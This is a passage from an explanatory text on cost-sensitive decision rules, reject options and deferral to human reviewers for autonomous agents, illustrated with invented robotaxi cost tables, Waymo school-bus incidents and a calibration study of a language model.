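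Decisions go wrong when someone mixes baselines within one true state. Suppose a designer enters a cost of 1 for blocking the lane after a side impact, and a cost of −1 for pulling over because it clears the lane. This counts the same benefit twice. The car would then pull over at any probability below 1 in 101, about double the risk that the original table allows. Elkan's remedy is to measure every entry as a change from the agent's position just before the decision.

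### Three states and three branches

With more than two true states, there is generally no single probability at which the best choice changes, so the agent has to compare the expected costs directly. Suppose the car may have had a side impact, run over loose debris or trapped a person, and that each has its own script. These figures are again invented:

| Branch | Side impact (60%) | Loose debris (37%) | Person underneath (3%) | Expected cost |
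|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull over | 0 | 1 | 200 | 6.37 |
| Drive on | 10 | 0 | 400 | 18.00 |
| Stay put | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1.34 |

The two most likely labels account for 97% of the probability, but neither label's script is the best branch. Running the script for the second most likely label, which is to drive on, would be worse than running the script for the first, because driving on has the highest expected loss of any branch.

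*From Data to Decision* suggests a simpler method for problems with many classes, which gives each class its own threshold based on one false-positive cost and one false-negative cost. This loses some of the information in the table, such as the difference between the cost of staying put after a side impact (1) and after running over debris (2). Several classes may also pass their thresholds at once, or none may.

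Sometimes the best branch under uncertainty would not be the best in any known state. Imagine that an object in the road is either a plastic bag or a person:

| Branch | Plastic bag (95%) | Person (5%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0 | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Slow down gently | 2 | 100 | 6.9 |
| Brake as hard as possible | 20 | 0 | 19.0 |

On these figures, slowing down gently is the best branch whenever the probability of a person is between about 0.2% and 15%, although it would never be the best branch if the object's identity were certain. A designer who writes the ideal script for each label would therefore leave it out, and an agent that looks up scripts by label could never run it.

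### Applying costs before or after training

Designers can apply the costs to a finished classifier's probabilities, as above, or build them into its training by making costly cases count for more. Elkan gives a formula for the second method. If a classifier normally uses the threshold $p_0$ and the designer wants it to behave as if the threshold were $p^*$, the number of negative training examples should be multiplied by

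$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*}\cdot\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}$$

For the car, $p^*$ is 1/201 and $p_0$ is normally 1/2, so the multiplier is 1/200. The designer could keep one in every 200 recordings with no person under the car, or keep them all and weight each by 1/200.

With perfect learning, both methods would lead to the same choices. But a reweighted classifier no longer outputs ordinary probabilities. When the true probability of a person underneath is 5%, it should output about 91%, because such cases counted 200 times as much in training. If the costs change, for instance because the car is on a motorway, where stopping is more dangerous, its designers have to retrain the classifier or mathematically undo the weights, whereas if they had kept the probabilities separate from the costs, they would only need to change the table.

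Elkan recommended training on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, because he found rebalancing the data had little effect on the learning methods he examined. Autor and colleagues tested this with modern neural networks that detected heart and lung conditions in chest X-rays or recognised everyday images. In most of their tests, errors on one chosen class counted 99 times as much as errors on the others. They compared networks trained with those weights to networks that were trained without them and had their output probabilities adjusted for the weights afterwards.

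Adjusting for the costs after training gave a lower average weighted error than weighting during training in all seven comparisons, with reductions of 7% for pneumonia and 27% for pictures of cats. The final labels improved less. A score that counts correct labels by their weights rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia, but stayed the same for an enlarged heart and for infiltration, a type of lung abnormality. Autor and colleagues attribute the difference to the training weights. If one class counts 99 times as much, a network can do well by giving that class a high score almost every time, so it gains little from learning to tell the cases apart. Weighted training still clearly beat unweighted training with no later adjustment.

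Medical data show the same pattern. In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained prediction models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, after duplicating, inventing or discarding cases until both outcomes were equally common. This barely changed how well the models ranked patients by risk, and the few changes were mostly for the worse, but it made the predicted probabilities less accurate. In one model for undiagnosed diabetes, discarding cases raised the average squared error of the probabilities from 0.027 to 0.184, although the ranking was as good as before. An agent that multiplied those probabilities by costs would get the expected costs wrong. *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models* (2025), a simulation study, found that adjusting the probabilities afterwards could not always repair such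 damage.

Some results favour changing the training data. *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* (Musayev, 2026) compared methods on 45 tasks, 30 of them artificial. Moving the threshold raised the F1 score by an average of 0.059, and adding artificial examples of the rare class before moving the threshold raised it by 0.076. Most of the extra gain came from one type of model, a small neural network. F1 combines the share of positive cases a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. It ignores how much each error costs, so a higher score need not mean a lower total cost.

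Ferzana (2026), in *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction*, reports a larger apparent gain from weighting. A simple classifier watched a simulated robot for signs that it was about to come too close to an obstacle:

| Method | Near-misses predicted | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced training | 85.1% | 14.3% |
| Moved threshold | 91.8% | 23.7% |
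| Training weighted by cost | 98.5% | 33.3% |

The weighted classifier caught more near-misses but also raised more false alarms, and Ferzana did not test the unweighted classifier at a threshold low enough to raise as many. A related comparison suggests how much this matters. A more elaborate weighting scheme, which raised the costs when the robot was moving fast, near an obstacle or unsure of its sensor readings, caught 99.8% of near-misses. When Ferzana set both weighting schemes to the same false-alarm rate, they caught 98.6% and 98.4%, so most of the elaborate scheme's advantage had come from raising the alarm more readily.

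Kang and Mussmann also found inconsistent benefits from including costs in training. They cite earlier research in which weighting the training examples had less effect as large networks kept training, because the networks eventually fitted every example anyway. *Predict then optimize or predict and optimize* (Vanderschueren and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches for costs that vary by case. According to Autor and colleagues, Vanderschueren and colleagues concluded that using costs in the final decision matters more than including them in training.

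Overall, the evidence supports applying costs after training, although the effect on final decisions is often small. scikit-learn now includes a tool for this. Weighting is still reasonable when a classifier produces labels but no usable probabilities.

Both methods are harder to use when a state is very rare. Musayev found that tuning a threshold on data helped less when the rare class made up under about 1% of cases, probably because there were too few examples to locate the best threshold. Calculating the threshold from costs avoids this problem, but only if the probabilities are accurate.

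### What the rule takes for granted

The rule puts all harms on one scale. A figure of 200 implies that dragging one person is as bad as blocking 200 lanes, and many people would refuse to compare them this way. Giving safety absolute priority over delay would avoid the comparison, but the car could then never move again after a collision, because the probability of a person underneath is never exactly zero. Any rule that lets the car move implies some ratio between the harm of injury and the harm of delay, even if the designers haven't written it down.

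The exact rate matters only when the choice is close. At a probability of 5%, people who put the cost above 19 agree that the car should stay put. At 0.4%, someone who says 200 and someone who says 300 disagree, and they then need to ask where their figures came from.

The rule also assumes that the probabilities are known. Hu (2011) derives a general version of the threshold in *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?*, assuming that all the relevant distributions are known exactly, but concedes that this may never be true in practice. The lower the threshold, the more a small error matters. If the classifier reports 0.4% when the true figure is 5%, the car pulls over and incurs an expected cost of 10 instead of 0.95. An error of the same size around 60% would not change the car's action.

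The rule also cannot choose a branch that is missing from the table. Asking a remote operator for help might have a lower cost than either pulling over or staying put, but the car won't consider it unless someone has listed it. Omitting the true state is more dangerous. If the designers leave out the "person underneath" column, pulling over always looks best, because it costs 0 and staying put costs 1 in the only state that remains.

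Finally, the rule gives a rare disaster the same weight as many small losses with the same total. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 collisions, each with a 0.4% probability that a person is under the car. Always pulling over would drag about four people, at a cost of 800, while always staying put would needlessly block about 996 lanes, at a cost of 996, so under the rule the cars pull over.

Someone who finds this unacceptable may just think 200 is too low. Any figure above 249 would make the cars stay put. The rule can accommodate both that objection and the view that a disaster with ten victims is more than ten times as bad as one with a single victim, because both concern the numbers in the table.

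A deeper objection is that adding up harms ignores who suffers them. The four victims suffer terrible injuries so that about a thousand other groups of road users can avoid a short delay, and no victim receives anything in return. Giving injuries more weight doesn't answer this objection, because it only increases the number of delays needed to justify an injury.

The best argument for the rule is that a fleet makes the same kind of choice many times. Over thousands of collisions, its average cost should be close to the expected cost, so by the designers' figures any other rule would do more harm in total. This argument is weaker for a disaster so rare that it may happen once or never. It is also weaker when every car runs the same software, because one mistaken assumption can make them all wrong together.

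### Minimax and limits on risk

Under the minimax rule, the agent chooses the branch whose worst possible cost is lowest. In the two-state example, pulling over costs at most 200 and staying put costs at most 1, so the car stays put.

This rule needs no probabilities, so it is attractive when there is little evidence about how often each state occurs. It also suits cases where an opponent chooses the state. A computer intruder can study a company's defences and do whatever they treat as unlikely, so past frequencies may be a poor guide.

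However, minimax also does not take account of good evidence. The car would stay put after every collision, even if several cameras showed that nobody was underneath. The choice can also depend on the most extreme state the designers include. Suppose they add a state in which a lorry is about to hit the stationary car, with a cost of 300 for staying put and zero for pulling over. Staying put now has a higher worst cost than pulling over, so the car pulls over after every collision, however unlikely the lorry is.

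Even harm that no branch could prevent can change which branch minimax selects. If the designers add 150 to both entries for "person underneath" to reflect the injuries from the first impact, the worst cost of pulling over becomes 350 and the car stays put again. A variant called minimax regret avoids this by measuring each cost relative to the lowest cost in the same state, but it still ignores probabilities.

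A capped-risk rule sets a limit on one kind of harm and minimises the other costs within that limit. Chzhen, Hebiri and Taturyan (2025), in *Randomized multi-class classification under system constraints*, describe how to adjust a trained classifier to meet such limits without retraining it. They prove that, under mild conditions, the best rule assigns a penalty to each limited harm, adds it to the ordinary cost of each action and chooses the action with the lowest total. The limits and the data together determine the penalties.

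An invented example shows how this works. A fleet expects 1,000 collisions of three kinds:

| Number of collisions | Probability of a person underneath | Expected number of people underneath |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | 0.01% | 0.09 |
| 90 | 0.3% | 0.27 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.50 |

If dragging someone has a cost of 200, cars that minimize expected cost pull over in the first two groups. They drag an expected 0.36 people and block about 10 lanes needlessly. If a regulator allows at most 0.2 expected draggings, the cars can pull over in all 900 of the safest collisions, which uses up 0.09. The remaining 0.11 is enough for about 37 of the 90 collisions in the middle group. The other 53 cars in that group stay put and block their lanes.

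The limit has the same effect as setting the cost of dragging someone at about 332 instead of 200. At that cost, the two branches are equally good for the middle group. A capped-risk rule therefore still assigns a cost to injury. The regulator sets it indirectly by choosing how much harm to allow, whereas designers using a cost matrix set it directly and the amount of harm follows.

People may find it easier to agree on a maximum number of injuries than on a cost for each injury, and a regulator can check the limit against accident records. If collisions become more dangerous, the number of people dragged can rise under a fixed cost. A limit holds that number down if the designers update the rule, but this results in more blocked lanes.

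The limit also has drawbacks. Unless injuries count among the ordinary costs too, the rule doesn't favor fewer injuries once the limit is met, even where preventing them would add little to those costs. It also depends on accurate probabilities, like the rule of least expected cost. In this example, meeting the limit exactly means that cars in identical situations must act differently, with something like a coin toss deciding which pull over. That would be hard to defend to someone whose car had moved. The designers could instead have every car in the middle group stay put, which would reduce the expected number of people dragged to 0.09 but block about 37 more lanes.

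## When should the agent decline to choose, and who decides instead?

The engineer C. K. Chow introduced the reject option in a 1957 paper on machines that read printed characters, and returned to it in 1970. The option lets a classifier give no label. A machine that could not read a smudged character reliably would set it aside for a person to inspect. Designers who use this approach have to decide how uncertain the classifier must be before it declines to choose. If their system controls a car, they also have to decide what the car does while a person is deciding.

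### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct label costs nothing, any wrong label costs 1 and a rejection costs $r$. If the agent picks the most probable true state, its expected cost is the probability that it is wrong, which is $1 - \max_s P(s \mid x)$. Rejecting is cheaper when that probability is greater than $r$, so the agent should reject when

$$\max_s P(s \mid x) < 1 - r$$

If declining to choose is a tenth as bad as making an error, the agent should give a label only when it is at least 90% sure.

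The reject option is useful only if its penalty, $r$, is low enough. With $K$ possible states, the most probable one has a probability of at least $1/K$, so an agent that chooses it has at most a $1 - 1/K$ chance of being wrong. With two states, that chance is at most 0.5, so the agent should never reject if $r$ is 0.5 or more.

Chow worked out in 1970 how errors fall as rejections rise. Cases at the edge of the reject region have an error probability of $r$. At $r = 0.1$, rejecting ten more of them removes about one error. At $r = 0.01$, removing one error takes about a hundred more rejections. Each additional rejection therefore removes fewer errors as the agent rejects more.

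### Two thresholds when errors cost different amounts

When one error is worse than the other, the agent needs a separate threshold for each. Let $p$ be the probability that a condition is present, and let correct choices cost nothing. Acting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_{FP}$, not acting has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$, and rejecting costs $r$. Rejecting is the cheapest of the three when

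$$\frac{r}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{r}{C_{FP}}$$

Below the lower threshold the agent should treat the condition as absent, and above the upper one it should act. The lower threshold is below the upper one only if

$$r < \frac{C_{FP}\,C_{FN}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}}$$

The right-hand side is the expected loss at the point where acting and not acting are equally good. The agent has most to gain from an answer at that point, so a rejection is never worthwhile if its loss is greater than this.

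In the earlier example of a car that has just had a collision, pulling over with a person underneath has a loss of 200, and staying put and blocking a lane needlessly has a loss of 1. If declining to choose has a loss of 0.3, the car should decline whenever the probability that a person is underneath is between 0.15% and 70%. At 5%, the expected loss is 0.3 for declining, 0.95 for staying put and 10 for pulling over.

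The simple version of Chow's rule does not account for this difference in losses. At a probability of 1%, a car following the rule would accept the label "side impact" and pull over, with an expected loss of 2.

### Rejection is also an action

A character that the software leaves unread can wait for a clerk, but a car or a patient can't wait that long. Cruise's remote staff took roughly five seconds to connect after the San Francisco crash, and a car at 35 mph covers about 78 metres in that time. If a defibrillator doesn't classify a patient's rhythm because it is uncertain, it gives no shock while the uncertainty lasts, which is close to a false negative if the rhythm is shockable.

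So the cost of rejecting generally depends on the true state, and rejection needs its own row in the cost matrix. The entries in that row depend on the fallback, the response that runs when the agent chooses no ordinary branch. For a car that has already stopped, the obvious fallback is to stay where it is, but even that can do harm. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* describes a blackout in San Francisco in which hundreds of Waymo robotaxis stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles. In Austin, Texas, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo car.

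The agent also needs a fallback for when it asks for help and nobody answers. Aurora (2026), a self-driving truck company, told US Senator Edward J. Markey that its trucks would then carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Markey's office, found that several rely on a similar response. It objects that this assumes the vehicle can pull over safely without the help it has just asked for. The San Francisco dragging supports the objection, since pulling over caused the harm.

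### Modelling the person who receives the case

Chow's rule gives every rejection the same price, whatever happens to the case next. Learning to defer replaces that price with a model of the person or system that will receive the case. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, set out the difference using an objective that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020:

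$$L = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-d)\,\ell_M + d\,\ell_H\big] + c\,P(d = 1)$$

Here $d$ is 1 when the system defers a case and 0 when it decides for itself, $\ell_M$ is the loss from the machine's decision, $\ell_H$ is the loss from the person's, and $c$ is the cost of asking. Without the term for the person's loss, this becomes a fixed-cost reject option. With it, the best policy for a given classifier is to defer when

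$$\mathbb{E}[\ell_M - \ell_H \mid x] \geq c$$

The machine should defer when the expected benefit of a person's decision outweighs the burden of asking. Two collisions might be equally hard for a car to classify, even though a side camera has a clear view under the car in one and is covered in mud in the other. A rule that defers whenever the car's confidence falls below a fixed threshold treats them alike. A deferral rule can instead be trained to reflect that remote staff do well with a clear picture but no better than the car without one.

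Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer in 2018. Mozannar and Sontag later developed a way to train the classifier and the deferral rule together, by treating "defer" as one more class the network can choose. They proved that their training loss was consistent, meaning that with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising it leads to the best possible division of labour. Later researchers found that such losses can still fit real data poorly. In 2023, Mozannar and others showed that finding the best pair of a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule is, in general, computationally intractable.

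Much of the recent work leaves the classifier unchanged and learns only when to defer, because retraining a large model is expensive. Soen and colleagues do this by creating two reweighted versions of the data, one favouring cases the machine handles well and the other favouring cases the expert handles well. The system defers a case that is more typical of the expert's version than of the machine's. In their experiments, this method was competitive with others and held up better on corrupted data.

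### A test on river temperatures

More elaborate deferral rules don't always save money. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) compares several on a classifier that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, a temperature that can harm salmon. In the paper's main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100, a false alarm costs 3 and having an expert check a day costs 1. By the formula above, asking a perfect expert is worthwhile when the probability of a warm day is between 1% and about 67%.

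The classifier was right on 92.7% of the 1,208 test days. Yu and colleagues left it unchanged and varied only the policy for using its output:

| Policy | Days reviewed | Average cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, threshold set from the costs | 0% | 0.596 |
| Chow's rule, using the classifier's own confidence | 31.0% | 0.416 |
| EcoTrust, using a learned estimate of the error risk | 44.0% | 0.567 |
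| First hand-written rule | 74.8% | 1.244 |
| Second hand-written rule | 55.1% | 0.814 |

EcoTrust, Yu and colleagues' own method, combines the classifier's confidence with five other kinds of warning sign, such as disagreement between models. It ranked days by their risk of error slightly better than confidence alone did, but using it led to a higher total penalty. When a missed warm day is penalized 100 times as heavily as a review, the system has to distinguish a risk just under 1% from one just over it, and EcoTrust had only 1,195 examples to learn that from.

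Two methods adapted from learning to defer did worse still, with costs of 1.048 and 1.310 per day. Having a perfect expert check every day would have cost 1 per day. This isn't a fair trial of Mozannar and Sontag's approach, though, because the classifier could not learn alongside the deferral rule and the expert decisions used in training were simulated. When Yu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 12 other ready-made classifiers, EcoTrust had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of them. The results suggest starting with the simple rule and adding to it only if a test on the actual costs shows that the addition lowers them.

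In unfamiliar conditions, EcoTrust also falls back on treating the classifier as no better than a coin toss. At ten other river stations, this sent every day's decision to the expert. That was the cheapest policy at eight of the ten, but this assumes the expert was never wrong and never too busy.

### How good the reviewer has to be

Real reviewers make mistakes. Suppose a remote reviewer is wrong at a rate $e$, whichever state is the true one, and the car does what the reviewer's answer implies. The formula that Yu and colleagues use for deferral then gives the car in the example an expected cost of

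$$E(\text{ask}) = 0.3 + e\,\big(200p + (1-p)\big)$$

The 0.3 pays for the review. The rest is the chance that the reviewer is wrong multiplied by what the mistake would cost on average. When $p$ is 5%, this comes to $0.3 + e(10 + 0.95)$, or $0.3 + 10.95e$. Staying put without asking costs 0.95, so asking is better only if

$$e < \frac{0.95 - 0.3}{10.95} \approx 0.059$$

Asking the reviewer helps only if the reviewer is wrong less than about 6% of the time. Asking lowers the expected loss to 0.52 if the reviewer is wrong 2% of the time, but raises it to about 1.4 at 10%, in which case the car would do better to stay put.

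The limit becomes much stricter as the probability of a person underneath rises:

| Probability of a person underneath | Best branch without asking | Its expected cost | Highest reviewer error rate at which asking is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | Pull over | 0.60 | 19% |
| 1% | Stay put | 0.99 | 23% |
| 5% | Stay put | 0.95 | 5.9% |
| 20% | Stay put | 0.80 | 1.2% |
| 50% | Stay put | 0.50 | 0.2% |

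At 50%, the car has a safe option with an expected loss of only 0.5, and a mistaken "all clear" from the reviewer would probably be a disaster. Reviewer error therefore narrows the range in which the car should ask. The range runs from 0.15% to 70% with a perfect reviewer, but ends at about 14% with one who is wrong 2% of the time.

Nearly all the danger comes from the reviewer missing a person, which accounts for 10 of the 10.95. Holding the car needlessly accounts for the other 0.95. A reviewer who never missed anyone could needlessly hold 60% of the harmless cars and still be worth asking. A company that scores its reviewers on accuracy alone can't tell these mistakes apart, and one that scores them on speed may encourage them to miss people.

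Since only an "all clear" is dangerous, the car could require two reviewers to give one independently before it moves. If each is wrong 10% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss a person only 1% of the time. The expected loss is then about 0.88, including 0.6 for the two reviews. This is better than staying put, even though asking either reviewer alone would not be worthwhile.

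Two reviewers' mistakes are probably related, because both people see the same dark or blurred video. A reviewer's mistakes may also coincide with the classifier's. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a decision-maker who is wrong 10% of the time when a reference expert is right, and 60% of the time when the expert is wrong. If the expert is wrong in a fifth of cases, the decision-maker's overall error rate is 20%. That average would badly mislead a designer who wanted help mainly with the cases the expert gets wrong. Reviewers therefore need testing on the kinds of case the agent sends them. The tests should also reproduce working conditions, since the operator in Tempe could probably have seen the pedestrian in time if she had been watching the road.

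Yu and colleagues show that deferring a group of cases makes a system more accurate only if the reviewer gets more of them right than the classifier would. In their river data, the reviewer had to be right about 93% of the time. An agent that weights one type of error much more heavily than the other will defer many cases it would have got right, so its reviewers need high accuracy to do better.

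### Delay and a full queue

The figure of 0.3 applies only if someone answers at once. Suppose each minute of waiting adds 0.1 because the car is blocking a lane. With a reviewer who is wrong 2% of the time, the expected loss from asking is 0.52 plus 0.1 per minute, so asking is worthwhile only if the answer arrives within about 4.3 minutes.

When Markey's office asked the companies about delays, they reported one-way averages ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds. Waymo reported 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 for its overseas staff. These figures cover only the signal's travel time, and the person still has to look at the scene and understand it. The delay can be far longer if other cars are already waiting for help.

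Waiting times grow steeply as reviewers get busier. In the standard model of a single reviewer, with requests arriving at random and answers taking a minute on average, a car waits one minute for its turn if the reviewer is busy half the time, four minutes at 80%, and nine minutes at 90%. On the figures above, a reviewer who is busy 80% of the time is already too slow to be worth asking.

A large team copes better when requests happen to bunch together. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that, as of February, the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. If each answer took a minute, 70 agents could handle 1.4 requests per car per hour. Whether that is enough depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies declined to tell Markey's office. A team of any size would struggle if a single event made many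 cars request help at once. If 700 cars did so, the last would wait about nine minutes for an agent.

Yu and colleagues prove that when there are more requests than reviewers, the best policy is to review the cases with the largest expected benefit from review. Each extra review then adds no more benefit than the one before it. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, reach a similar result for a system with two thresholds and a fixed review budget. They assume a perfect reviewer and, in the simplest case, count both kinds of error equally, so the most valuable cases to review are those with a predicted probability closest to 50%.

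With the car's unequal costs, review is most valuable for cases near the action threshold of 0.5%. A perfect review saves about 0.7 at the threshold, after subtracting its own cost, but only 0.2 at 50%, where the car would stay put anyway. This ranking applies only to deciding whether the car should move. A car with a 50% chance of a person underneath also needs an ambulance, and a company that used the same queue for both purposes would put less urgent cases ahead of more urgent ones.

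### The school bus in Austin

Waymo's cars can request help from people, and a case from Austin shows how this can go wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives the basic facts, but it is preliminary and the board may still revise it.

At about 7:55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended two stop arms, the hinged stop signs on its side. Because the road had no divider, Texas law required drivers in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

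Three other cars then passed the bus. The Waymo car sent its remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. The car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and nobody crashed.

The Waymo car had already taken the right action when it asked for help. Its fallback also had little downside, since it only had to wait until the bus moved off. As the table of reviewer error rates shows, a reviewer has to be almost perfect to be worth asking in that situation.

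### A yes-or-no question makes the person another classifier

In Austin, the agent had to provide a label, not say whether it was safe to pass. The exchange that the NTSB describes did not mention that a "No" would send the car past the bus. The software turned the answer into an action, as it would have with a label from a neural network.

A one-word answer also hides doubt, because an agent limited to "yes" or "no" can't say "probably not" or "I can't see the lights from here". The question asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. An agent who answered "No" could have meant that it was some other vehicle, that it was a school bus with its lights off, or that the picture didn't show any lights.

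An agent that asks a person for help should treat the answer as evidence and combine it with what it has already observed. Suppose, for illustration, that a car is 90% sure it is facing a school bus with active signals, and the person it asks is wrong 5% of the time. Out of 1,000 such cases, 900 have active signals, and the person wrongly says "No" in 45 of them. The person correctly says "No" in 95 of the other 100. After a "No", the probability of active signals is therefore 45 in 140, or 32%, so a car that simply obeys a "No" will pass an active school bus about one time in three. If passing an active bus is 200 times as bad as waiting needlessly, a "No" would justify driving on only if the person were wrong less than about once in 1,800 answers.

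Waymo describes the role of its staff more modestly. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports the company's statement that they advise the cars but "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". Only a separate team in the United States that responds to crashes and safety incidents can move a stopped car. The distinction between advising and controlling is important for security and steering, but it matters less when a car has stopped because it lacks one fact, since whoever supplies that fact chooses which scripted action the car takes.

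Waymo also told Markey's office that its software can reject a suggestion from remote staff, and the other companies gave similar assurances. Markey's report argues that the Austin case casts doubt on these assurances. The safeguard is also weakest when the person's answer matters most, because software needs strong evidence of its own to overrule a person, and it mostly asks for help when it lacks that evidence.

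Other possible causes in the report include a slow connection and an agent without a US driving licence, but neither has much support yet. Waymo exempts only overseas staff from needing a US licence, and this agent was in Michigan. A connection delay of a fraction of a second would hardly matter, because the bus had been standing there while several cars went by.

It would help if the software asked about the bus and the lights separately, offered "can't tell" as an answer, and said what the car will do next. Montreuil and colleagues study a formal version of this problem, in which a system chooses both whom to ask and what extra information to give them. Each source of information carries a penalty, and the system should use the source when it expects the information to reduce that person's losses by more than the penalty. Information that helps one expert may not help another. The researchers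 tested their method on text-based fact-checking and a second standard dataset, so we don't yet know how much it would help someone watching video from a car.

### The recall and the federal investigations

The January case is one of many, and remote staff did not cause all of them. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped at a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off. A news report of this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration to open an investigation in October (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

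In December 2025 Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars and explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that manufacturers complete for NHTSA. Waymo had programmed its cars not to block priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release that it deployed widely in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software could treat a car that was correctly waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and make it drive on to clear the way.

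The software could make this mistake without a wrong answer from a person. It misjudged the situation and ran a script that would have been considerate in a different one, much as Cruise's taxi did when it pulled over. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and reported no collisions. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated every car to prioritize waiting for a school bus with active signals over keeping out of the way.

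Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that Austin's school district counted five more violations in November, after Waymo had said its updates resolved the problem. The district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day. Waymo refused, saying the corrected software did better than human drivers. More cases followed in January, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* describes another on 25 March.

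In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. NHTSA will assess the correction and look for the causes of the later incidents, but opening the query is not a finding that the correction failed. Austin's school district has documented 19 school bus violations, and Atlanta's schools six.

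Waymo replies that it has had no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is some evidence of improvement, but those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. Citations also depend on someone recording the violation. Koopman notes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin has cameras on its buses, whereas Atlanta relies on people happening to see a car pass.

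The comparison with human drivers is also in dispute. According to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), Austin's school district has reported thousands of illegal passes in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so the totals don't show which group has the higher rate. Koopman puts Waymo's rate at perhaps ten times that of human drivers, but calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure. A firm comparison would require knowing how many stopped school buses each group encounters.

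The NTSB has not determined a probable cause for the January incident or the others, despite the headline in School Bus Fleet. The wrong answer from Michigan explains why one car moved off when it did, but not why the software needed help, why it accepted the answer, or why other cars passed other buses. Koopman warns against presuming the causes before the final report, which he expected 12 to 24 months after the investigation began in January 2026.

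## What if the agent's probabilities are wrong?

An agent that weighs consequences treats its probabilities as accurate. If a car's software gives a 0.3% chance that a person is underneath, about 3 in every 1,000 collisions with that score should have someone underneath. Researchers call this agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (2024) uses the example of weather forecasts, where it should rain on 60% of the days with a 60% forecast.

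An agent needs predictions that are calibrated and that also separate dangerous cases from safe ones. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every day can be perfectly calibrated without helping anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Measuring calibration

The usual test sorts predictions into bands and compares the average stated probability in each band with what happened. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, did this for a language model, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, working on unsolved problems in geometry. The model listed 100 conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, gave a probability for each and then tried them all. After removing problems that already had solutions or had faulty statements, the researchers had 87 left:

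| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated probability | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% |

The expected calibration error summarises such a table in one number. It is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

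$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\left|\bar{p}_b - \bar{y}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in band $b$, $n$ is the total number of cases, $\bar{p}_b$ is the average stated probability in the band and $\bar{y}_b$ is the observed frequency. For the conjectures, the formula gives 51 percentage points. The model's probabilities added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it found nine.

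The probabilities still ranked the problems fairly well. A randomly chosen solved problem would have a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time. A mathematician could use the scores to decide what to try first, but an agent that used them to calculate expected losses would make serious mistakes. The study covers only probabilities of 50% or more, because the model chose only problems it had rated that high.

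Another common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. It penalises both poor calibration and poor separation of successes from failures. The model scored 0.351, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

### Small average errors and extreme thresholds

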